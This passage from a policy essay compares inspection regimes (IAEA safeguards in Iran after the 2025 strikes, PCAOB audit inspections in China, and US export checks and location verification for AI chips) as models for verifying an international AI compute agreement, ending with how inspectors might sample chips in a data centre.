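The uranium enriched to 60% causes the most concern, because enriching to that level takes nearly all the work needed to reach the 90% that bomb designers prefer. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, and the IAEA estimated the rest from the plants' operating history. The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, so the stock could supply about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within one month, but by mid-November 2026 inspectors had not seen the stock for seventeen months.

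According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the uranium enriched to 60% probably survived the strikes of June 2025. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. But satellites can't show whether the uranium survived, because cylinders of hexafluoride can fit into a car and can't be counted from orbit when they are inside a tunnel.

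If inspectors eventually reach the tunnels and find 399 kilograms of the 60% uranium, the missing 42 kilograms would contain about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for one bomb. The missing material might have leaked out when a bomb hit, it might lie under rubble, or someone might have removed it. Iran's operating records could help inspectors work out what happened, as South Africa's did when it opened its former weapons programme to the IAEA in 1993, but the bombs may have destroyed some of Iran's records. Finding all 440.9 kilograms would be much more reassuring, but inspectors would still need to check the other nine tonnes of uranium, because a hidden plant could have enriched some of that instead.

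A hidden enrichment plant would need centrifuges, and the IAEA can't tell how many Iran has built since 2021, when the agency's record of them ends. Before the war, the IAEA warned that it could no longer reconstruct the missing years of production, because it would have to rely on whatever documents Iran chose to show.

A gap in the monitoring of AI chips would be even harder to repair. Chips look the same after three months of training a forbidden model, so inspectors who returned to find every chip in its rack could not tell how the chips had been used during those months unless the logs had survived intact.

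### The case that Iran must admit inspectors

The IAEA maintains that Iran can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The agreement stays in force as long as Iran belongs to the NPT. A member can leave the NPT if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but Iran has not left, and the treaty has no provision for a member to stop inspections while remaining a party.

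Article 68 of the agreement also requires Iran to send a special report without delay if an unusual incident may have caused a loss of nuclear material. Bombing a uranium store is an unusual incident, so Iran's duty to inform the IAEA became more urgent after the attacks.

In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". This resembles force majeure, which in international law excuses a state from a duty when an irresistible force makes it materially impossible to perform. But "impracticable" is weaker than "impossible". Force majeure could excuse Iran from admitting inspectors to a collapsed tunnel with unexploded bombs in it, at least until someone cleared it. It can hardly excuse Iran from submitting a written report, or from admitting inspectors to a research reactor they visited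 without trouble in 2025. The four Western governments also cite the IAEA's view that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors away from the damaged plants.

Iran can't use its attackers' wrongs to justify withdrawing access either. International law sometimes lets a state respond to an illegal act by suspending duties it owes to the wrongdoer. But Iran owes its safeguards duties to the IAEA and the other members of the NPT, most of which had no part in the bombing.

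### Iran's grievance

The IAEA's General Conference has resolved that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's own statute. Grossi reminded the Board of this on the day Israel attacked. But the resolutions set no penalty for such an attack. After bombing three inspected sites, the United States kept its seat on the Board and went on sponsoring resolutions against Iran. Three months after the bombing, the *U.S. Statement* (2025) insisted that Iran "does not get to pick and choose" how to carry out its safeguards obligations.

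The United States and Israel, which attacked Iran, are both under lighter inspection than Iran, since the United States has a voluntary offer agreement and Israel an item-specific one. Iran's mission to the IAEA complained that the Board "embraces the aggressor as a member", according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG's "flawed resolutions"*. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reverses cause and effect.

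Najafi's argument is partly right, because the bombing did stop inspections at Natanz and Fordow. But the attacks can't explain the uranium at Varamin, the cleaning of the sites or the 2021 cuts, which all came earlier. They also can't explain why Iran still hasn't sent a report.

Iran has an understandable reason for withholding that report, since it might help the next attack. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi for regular reports on Iran's uranium, including its locations. The United States receives those reports as a Board member, and the Board often releases them to the public a few days later. Gharibabadi has also suggested that inspections of the damaged plants are really meant to measure how well American weapons worked. He offered no evidence, but any military would want that information. The IAEA has repeatedly offered to take Iran's security concerns into account, and it could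 presumably keep exact locations out of its reports, but it can't promise that nobody will bomb the sites again.

This does not release Iran from its duty, but it makes the refusal weaker evidence of cheating. In the earlier example, a refusal raised the chance of a breach from 50% to about 98% when only 2% of compliant states would refuse. After a bombing, many more compliant states might refuse. If 80% did, the same refusal would raise the chance only to about 53%. The main evidence against Iran is therefore the earlier uranium traces and a stock of 60% uranium that no other state without nuclear weapons has built up.

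Iran declared its nuclear plants under comprehensive safeguards and admitted inspectors to them, and the plants were later bombed. Other governments may conclude that declaring a site makes it a target. India and Pakistan addressed this risk in 1988 by agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. A treaty on AI compute could include the same promise for declared data centres, although its value would depend on whether states kept it.

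## Audits of Chinese companies listed in America

For more than a decade, China kept American inspectors away from the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed in the United States. In 2022 it let them in, after Congress passed a law that would eventually have banned those companies' shares from American markets if China kept refusing. No treaty required China to allow the inspections, and nobody threatened force.

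### What the inspectors check

A company that sells shares to the American public has to publish accounts, and an outside accounting firm, the auditor, checks them. The auditor keeps work papers recording its tests and the evidence it relied on. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect auditors. Its inspectors do not repeat the audits, but read the work papers from some of them and question the firm's staff to find out whether the firm had enough evidence to approve the accounts.

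The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) must inspect every auditor of companies listed in America, including auditors abroad, at least once every three years. It must inspect those with more than 100 such clients every year. More than 50 foreign jurisdictions complied, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB Signs Statement of Protocol*. By November 2021, mainland China and Hong Kong were the only places where the PCAOB needed to inspect auditors but could not, according to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Affirms PCAOB Rules Implementing The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2021).

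Chinese officials objected that audit work papers might contain state secrets. YJ Fischer, an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, called that argument "questionable at best" in 2022. In 2013 the two sides had signed a memorandum on sharing audit documents. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) describes a report in which the PCAOB said the positions of the Chinese authorities had kept such agreements from working. American law required an auditor in Shanghai to hand over papers that Chinese law forbade it to share.

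In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about 300 million dollars of sales. The next month the Senate passed a bill on audit inspections without objection. In a June memorandum, the president called for action against "the Chinese practice of flouting American transparency requirements", according to Orrick's *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act Is Signed Into Law* (2021).

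### A ban fixed in advance

Congress passed the *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* in December 2020. Under the Act, the PCAOB decides whether it is "unable to inspect or investigate completely" the accounting firms in a foreign jurisdiction because of a position taken by an authority there. Because of the word "completely", a government can't avoid that finding by opening only some files. The finding also requires an official position, so one firm's refusal to cooperate isn't enough to justify it for a whole jurisdiction.

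Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, lack of access is enough to trigger the penalty. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does not have to show that any company's accounts are false. This avoids the kind of argument other governments had about what North Korea was hiding when it refused inspections.

The PCAOB must reconsider at least once a year whether a jurisdiction blocks inspection and publish the reasons for its decision, under a rule it describes in *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. If it finds that a jurisdiction blocks inspection, the SEC identifies every listed company that uses an auditor there. The Act counts a year against a company, as a "non-inspection year", if such an auditor prepared the audit for every annual report the company filed that year.

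After three such years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in the company's shares, on exchanges and in private deals between brokers. It cannot waive the ban. A company can end a first ban by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB has inspected, but one more non-inspection year brings the ban back for at least five years.

Congress tightened the Act on 29 December 2022, two weeks after the PCAOB announced that China had given it access. The amended text in the U.S. Code bans trading after two non-inspection years instead of three. The Senate had already voted for this change in June 2021, so Chinese officials negotiated in 2022 knowing that the deadline might come sooner.

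The amendment also closed a loophole. Originally, a blocked inspection counted only if the authority that blocked it was in the same jurisdiction as the auditor's office. Now the authority can be in any foreign jurisdiction, so an order from Beijing that closed a Singapore office to inspectors would count. An AI agreement would need the same provision, because the records may be in a different state from the data centre.

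A remaining weakness is that the years of refusal have to be consecutive, so a government could in principle refuse inspectors for two years, admit them in the third and start again, without ever causing a ban. Under the shorter count it could refuse every other year. This does limited damage to audit inspections, because American rules require auditors to keep their work papers for seven years and inspectors can read the old ones when they return. A data centre's logs, however, might be lost within a year of refusal.

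### From refusal to inspection

On 16 December 2021 the PCAOB found that the Chinese authorities were blocking inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong. It named 35 audit firms on the mainland and 28 in Hong Kong (Conventus Law, 2022). Fifteen of these firms had signed the audits of 191 listed companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion (PCAOB, 2021). The first trading bans could have come in early 2024.

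China began to make concessions within months. In April 2022 its securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials should lead any foreign inspection in China, and it started passing documents to PCAOB investigators. On 26 August the two sides signed a protocol under which the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its staff could see complete work papers, keep what they needed, and question anyone who had worked on the audits.

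The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, from September to November, to test whether China would keep the agreement it had signed. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), they inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and deliberately chose audits of the kind China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies.

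The inspectors started with five audits and added three during the work, one of them because a firm disclosed something new on the first day. The additions were a useful check, since the Chinese authorities could not have prepared all the files in advance. The inspectors read thousands of pages and asked to keep some of the documents, which China transferred in two batches, both on time. The PCAOB reported that nobody had withheld or blacked out anything.

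Eight audits are a small sample, but they were a hard test because inspectors asked for the files of China's most sensitive companies. If China had still meant to protect those companies, the inspectors would probably have met resistance. A random sample of eight from about 200 companies might easily have missed that resistance.

But American inspectors may have been about to lose access to the most sensitive files. On 12 August, two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including the oil producers PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and low trading volumes. Leaving also meant that American inspectors would have no right to inspect their future audits, and this very likely influenced their decision.

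On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its findings against China and Hong Kong, which reset the count of years to zero. By then the SEC had conclusively identified over 170 companies, according to National Law Review. The decision removed the threat of delisting from around 200 companies, including the online retailer Alibaba (Prentice, Xie and Heavey, 2022, *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access*).

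Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, pointed out that the PCAOB had judged only its access, not the quality of the audits. In its final reports, published in May 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. A deficiency means the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence, though the accounts may still be right. The PCAOB had said in 2022 that its early findings resembled those of first inspections in other countries.

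The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, credited the breakthrough to the leverage Congress had created (PCAOB, 2022). She had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports her account. Years of talks had produced little, and the two sides reached an agreement 20 months after the Act became law. China had other reasons to compromise in 2022, when its economy was slowing and shares in its technology companies had fallen steeply. Those problems made the threatened ban more damaging, so they are better seen as adding to the leverage than as a rival explanation.

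### Access in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB has used its access to punish firms. In November 2023 it fined PwC's Hong Kong affiliate $4 million and its mainland affiliate $3 million for failing to detect or prevent employees cheating on internal training exams (Murphy, 2024). In July 2025 it permanently barred a small Hong Kong firm over its work for Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

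No finding against any jurisdiction was in effect in December 2025, but American officials had begun to doubt the quality of the access. In February 2026 the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee that the PCAOB would examine whether there was "robust access by competent auditors operating under our rules" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). He was responding to suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026).

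In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of China's securities regulator and a deputy finance minister in Beijing. The trip came four years after the protocol and was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes it as part of an effort to keep the agreement going.

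Access is also less useful if inspectors are lenient. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* reports that after Williams left in July 2025, the PCAOB completed only five disciplinary cases over audits in the rest of the year, compared with 28 before her departure. The PCAOB still punishes some firms. It revoked another Hong Kong firm's registration in July 2026, according to Ho (2026) in *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raises the suspicion that inspectors are under pressure to go easy on the largest audit firms. If that is true, American investors would be poorly protected even if China fully honoured the protocol.

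### Whether the same threat would open data centres

The Act worked partly because its central rule applies to every country. The ban depends only on whether inspectors get access, and the PCAOB inspects American auditors too. Congress clearly had China in mind, since the Act also makes companies whose auditors can't be inspected name any Chinese Communist Party officials on their boards. China's securities regulator complained in 2020 that parts of the bill were aimed directly at China, but the United States could answer that it was asking for something dozens of other governments already allowed.

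Nobody could give that answer about AI compute today, because no group of states has accepted inspections of its data centres. Legislators could easily write a rule that denied some benefit to any state that kept inspectors out, but the first state to face it would have good grounds for feeling singled out. If the United States, which hosts most of the largest sites, enforced the rule abroad and kept its own data centres closed to inspectors, few people would believe the rule was even-handed, despite its general wording.

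China also had a lot to lose, though less than the companies' total value of 1.9 trillion dollars suggests. That total covered all markets, and a ban would have closed only the American one. Alibaba and several others already had a second listing in Hong Kong. A ban would also have hurt American shareholders, and a president might have been tempted to back down if the Act had left the choice to him.

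For AI, the obvious benefit to withhold is chips, though threatening to stop sales would put little pressure on a country that American export controls already bar from buying the best ones, unless opening its data centres would get those controls relaxed. Chips also keep working after delivery, so a government could import several years' supply and then turn inspectors away, whereas a listed company needs continued access to the stock exchange.

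Cloud services are closer to a stock-market listing in this respect, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer within minutes. ByteDance's rented chips in Norway and Tencent's reported lease in Indonesia suggest that Chinese companies value computing power abroad. The states that host those chips or are home to their owners would have to make the threat, and all the main ones would have to join in, or the customer would rent elsewhere. The threat would also do little against the United States, whose big AI companies have plenty of computing power at home. Those companies do want foreign customers, so a large market such as the European Union could threaten to exclude their AI services. Exclusion would also hurt European businesses that rely on those services, much as delisting would have hurt American shareholders.

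This kind of threat also weakens as the target finds substitutes. Chinese companies can list in Hong Kong, and China is building up its own chip industry. If the most sensitive computing ran on Chinese-made chips in Chinese data centres, the government could accept inspection of everything else and give up very little. It may have done the same with audits when PetroChina and Sinopec delisted from New York.

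The greatest difference from AI inspections is that the audit inspectors never had to enter a building on the mainland, let alone a defence site. In 2022 they read the mainland firm's files in Hong Kong. An AI inspectorate could get some of what it needs that way, such as customer lists, purchase records and training logs. But someone would still have to count the chips on site and check that the logs match what the chips did.

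The PCAOB also starts with a complete list of audits, because every listed company publicly files its accounts with the name of its auditor. Its inspectors only have to check that those audits were done correctly. An AI inspectorate would have no comparable list of sites, so a state could hide a whole site and still pass a test as strict as the one in Hong Kong.

The Act's timetable would also be too slow for AI. Even the shortened version allows two years of refusal, in which a developer could finish several large training runs. A limit of weeks would suit the danger better, but it would leave little time to negotiate. The United States and China needed 20 months to agree on terms for inspecting accountants' files, and it took nearly four more to establish that China was complying.

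## American checks on exported AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers American export controls, already sends officials abroad to check whether exported AI chips are where the buyer said they would be. These checks are the closest existing equivalent to cross-border inspection of AI compute. The officials work for the seller's government rather than an international body, and they also check many other goods, including machine tools and aircraft parts.

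### A visit by an export control officer

BIS calls these visits end-use checks. It makes a few before it allows a sale, to see whether the buyer is genuine, and the rest after the goods arrive. Analysts search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky sales. They notify the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer inspects the goods in person.

The officer then recommends one of three ratings, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). "Favorable" means that the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavorable" means that there are signs of a violation. If the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or could not be found, the rating is "unverified" rather than "unfavorable".

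Each check covers a particular export. An officer who comes to check 500 servers has no mandate to count 5,000 others in the same hall. IAEA inspectors in Israel are similarly limited to seeing the listed items.

American officers have no legal powers on foreign soil, so every check depends on the host government. Under a 2004 understanding with China, BIS asks the Chinese commerce ministry to arrange each visit, and Chinese officials accompany the American officers. BIS can't visit unless the ministry offers a date.

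### The 60-day deadlines

By October 2022 BIS had a backlog of Chinese companies that it had been unable to check, and on 7 October it set deadlines for the checks. According to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*, a law firm's summary, BIS generally starts to put a company on its Unverified List if the host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after the request. After another 60 days without a check, the company goes on the Entity List.

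Suppliers to a company on the Unverified List cannot use licence exceptions and need a signed statement from the company before they ship goods that require no licence. The Entity List is much harsher, because suppliers need a licence for most or all American goods and BIS often refuses one. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, said the purpose was "to prevent the risk of diversion of any U.S. technology", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022).

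JD Supra's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* notes that restrictions on a company escalate under this policy whether the company or its government caused the failure. That is hard on a company that would willingly allow a check, but it gives the company a reason to press its own ministry, as the threat of delisting did for Chinese companies over audits.

BIS added 31 Chinese companies to the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy, and removed nine. For companies already on the list, the second 60-day period began immediately, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, so it ended on 6 December. Later that month BIS removed 27 companies it had verified. It also moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing checks.

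China thus began to allow visits within about ten weeks, while it had taken far longer to agree to the audit inspections. BIS also put the policy's best-known target, the memory-chip maker YMTC, on the Entity List in December, but it gave a different reason, the risk that YMTC would supply companies already on the list.

### What the checks have found

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment, and officers stationed at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. The average was about 25 checks per country for the year, covering all kinds of controlled goods combined. BIS handled about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, and most American exports need no licence.

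The best figures on results come from 676 checks that BIS made in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 to stop goods from reaching Russia and Belarus. BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Officers therefore failed to complete about one check in seven, and the incomplete checks outnumbered the apparent violations by more than two to one.

The department's inspector general, an independent auditor, found that BIS staff sometimes failed to open an investigation after an unfavourable rating or to carry out the required follow-up after an unverified one. Of the 290 cases BIS had opened over exports to Russia and Belarus, seven were closed at the time of the audit. Such cases generally take four or five years.

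Analysts chose targets haphazardly. One searched sales from the previous 12 months, while another went back up to five years. Most did not say whether they used BIS's guide to priorities, and one had never heard of it. The analysts kept no record of why they picked one shipment over another. Without those records, neither BIS nor a foreign government could have tested a suspicion that BIS was singling out that country's companies. The OPCW's lottery at least produces scores and odds that members can examine.

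A second audit, by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026), covered China and Hong Kong. In the open cases the auditors reviewed, BIS managers had not made sure that the checks took place. The 2022 deadlines may have helped officers gain access to sites, but they work only if someone in Washington tracks overdue visits.

### How American rules sort states

The United States combines end-use checks with licensing rules that depend on the destination country. The most elaborate of these was the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. It placed 18 allies and partners in a top tier with almost unrestricted access to chips. China, Russia and about twenty other states under American arms embargoes formed the bottom tier, to which sales were effectively banned. All other countries were in the middle tier and could generally import chips up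 to a national limit.

The limit was measured in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The limit of 790 million TPP per country through 2027 was therefore equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

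The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It preferred deals with individual states, beginning with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to receive up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The UAE also promised to match its data-centre projects with investment in the United States, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*.

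In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries, but advanced chips can go there without a licence only if every recipient is on an approved list. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* reports that the list includes Emirati government agencies, certain American AI companies and two companies based in the UAE, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews it. An expiry date gives BIS some leverage after the chips are delivered, which a one-off export licence does not.

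A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally abolished the diffusion rule and imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS said that these five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The table is based on A&O Shearman's account and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

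| Destination | Terms for advanced AI chips from 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| China, Russia and other states under US arms embargoes, and Macau | BIS normally refuses a licence, but considers some less powerful chips for China and Macau case by case |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | BIS decides each licence case by case; recipients with an American parent need none if the exporter reports monthly |
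| United Arab Emirates | BIS normally grants a licence; approved recipients need none |
| Most countries that BIS lists for national-security or missile concerns | BIS normally grants a licence |
| Most other countries | No licence because of the destination |

A country on the missile list can thus start from a better position than Singapore. BIS answers that the new requirement concerns smuggling, which depends more on a country's ports, trading companies and customs service than on its missiles. BIS weighs how good a country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement when considering a licence for one of the five. Commerce may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

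The American exemption depends on who receives the chips. A Malaysian company building a data centre in Johor needs a licence, while an American company next door can receive the same chips without one. In exchange, the exporter must report each month the recipient, its ultimate parent, the chips' destination, and the number of each model, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Those reports would be very useful to an inspectorate because they amount to a running declaration of new chips by country.

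The November rule also applies after the chips are delivered. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere abroad will give companies from China or the other embargoed states access to more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s. ByteDance rents more than 2,000 B200 chips in Norway, with a combined TPP of at least 70 million. To keep serving ByteDance, the operator would apparently need an American licence by mid-February 2027, unless ByteDance uses the chips only to recommend content or products. Although Norway hosts the chips, its government has no part in the licensing decision.

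### Checking where a chip is

Because officers can visit very few buyers, Congress has looked for ways to have chips report their location. In the method lawmakers discuss most, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay puts a limit on the distance. In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer in 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in Hainan or on the mainland. Timing the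 chip's answers to several servers narrows the area further.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the server but can't speed it up, so a distant chip can't pass for a near one unless someone copies its key into a machine close to the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delay. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply. The method locates the chip but doesn't identify its user, so a chip in Johor would pass every test even if a Chinese company were using it over the internet.

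The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require this method. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have, within a year of the bill becoming law, a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has diverted them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic on-site audits" would be enough if the Commerce Department chose them. She objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare. This is a fair criticism of the wording, though the department could still make the audits unannounced.

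The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) explains that the bill does not require companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch, and that the Commerce Secretary could waive some requirements if they harmed American competitiveness. By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass that act, as they have every year for decades.

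The chip industry disputes whether the methods would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The timing method rests on simple physics, but the key might not stay secret in a chip that a smuggler has plenty of time to take apart.

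China objects to these checks. In July 2025 its internet regulator cited the American calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or off switches. A chip can reply to a timing request without giving anyone control over it, so the objection goes too far on that point. But the United States would probably not accept Chinese-made chips on the same terms, because the owner has to trust software that a foreign company wrote under a foreign government's orders, and a later update could add new functions.

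### The dispute over unequal treatment

The American case is that no state has a right to buy American chips, so the United States may set conditions on their sale and should send its few officers where smuggling is most likely. Two cases support focusing on Southeast Asia. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to China through companies in the region. An earlier case involved Thailand and Malaysia. These are accusations, but they concern real trade routes and would justify more checks there even if the United States had excellent relations with every government in the region.

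The treatment of the UAE is harder to justify this way. BIS cited the UAE's commitment to stop diversion, but also the country's military partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American attack on Iran in 2026. Helping in a war doesn't make a chip in Abu Dhabi harder to smuggle. The exemption for American companies has a similar weakness. An American parent company may be easier to prosecute, but the Super Micro case suggests that Americans also take part in diversion.

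Governments outside the favoured groups have complained about unequal treatment since the diffusion rule. The rule put ten members of the European Union in the top tier and the other seventeen in the middle one, and the European Commission objected that the EU was a single market and posed no security risk. Malaysia, which has less bargaining power, has required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025, and in November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. BIS put Malaysia on its list of five anyway. If such steps do not count in a country's favour in licence reviews, other governments will have little reason to copy them.

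In January 2025, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and obstructing trade between other countries. Its deeper complaint is about the purpose of the controls. BIS restricts chips to keep China from gaining computing power as well as to prevent particular misuses, so a Chinese company with perfect records may still be refused. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register opened a narrow route for some chips, but it capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what American customers received, regardless of how well the buyers behaved.

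### From a supplier's checks to a neutral system

An international body has taken over a supplier country's inspections before. In the 1950s the United States sold research reactors and fuel under agreements that let its own officials inspect them. Starting with Japan in 1963, it handed many of these inspections to the IAEA. It also opened a few of its own reactors to the agency, including the Yankee Rowe power station in Massachusetts in 1964.

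BIS could also share useful information with an international inspectorate, above all its sales records. If the inspectorate had the serial number and destination of every exported chip, it could compare them with a state's declaration. The location method would work just as well if a neutral body owned the servers and outside experts could read the software. The 60-day deadlines could apply to any host government.

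The transfer would still leave out the chips that matter most. Export controls don't apply to a data centre in Texas, and BIS has no sales records for chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China. A neutral system would need the United States to admit inspectors at home and China to supply its own manufacturers' records. In the 1960s the United States could open a few civilian reactors while giving up little, because its weapons came from other plants. It has no separate AI data centres to open in the same way, since the sites that serve ordinary customers also train its most advanced models.

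China would have its own reason not to declare all its chips. As long as the United States uses the same records to decide which Chinese companies to cut off, every chip China declares could help BIS find the next supplier to restrict. An inspectorate could promise to keep the records from BIS, but China would have to trust a body whose methods, and probably many of whose first staff, came from BIS.

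## Inspecting a data centre that admits inspectors

Inspectors admitted to a data centre start from the state's declaration of how many chips the site holds and what they have been used for. Baker and colleagues divide the checking into four tasks: establishing that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did no other work, and that the state has no undeclared chips elsewhere. Only the last task takes inspectors beyond the declared sites.

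### The building, the seals and the cameras

IAEA inspectors visit nuclear plants during construction and check them against the design plans, so that they later know about every room and pipe. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres, where a hidden room could hold undeclared chips. Inspectors would also look for unmetered generators and hidden power cables.

Power readings are better for detecting hidden chips at a small site than at a large one. If hidden chips draw as much power as declared ones, a thousand of them would add 10% to the power use of a site with 10,000 declared chips, which somebody would probably notice, but only 0.5% at a site with 200,000.

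Next, inspectors count the chips in the servers. The operator's software can list every serial number in seconds, but the operator controls that software, so inspectors have to open some servers and check the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, perhaps exempting people who own only a few. Location checks built into the chips could help between visits.

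A seal on a rack shows whether anyone has opened the rack, but doesn't keep them out. Technicians have to open racks to replace failed parts, so the operator would need to record each repair and a camera would need to film it. Data centres already have security cameras, but the inspectors' own cameras would need cases that show any tampering. Inspectors could watch the recordings on site so that no footage is sent over the internet.

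Inspectors could also stay permanently. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that warns of human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its notes cite American slaughterhouses, which may not operate without a federal inspector on site.

These checks reveal a site's size and layout, which a company might prefer to hide, but no model or customer data. Inspectors could start with existing equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The IAEA already uses similar methods at nuclear plants.

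### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't examine every chip at a site with 200,000, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. If the operator has removed or altered 1% of the chips, each chip the inspectors pick has a 99% chance of being in order. The chance that all 300 chips in a sample are in order is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that isn't. A sample of 300 works almost as well at a site with 200,000 chips as at one with 10,000.

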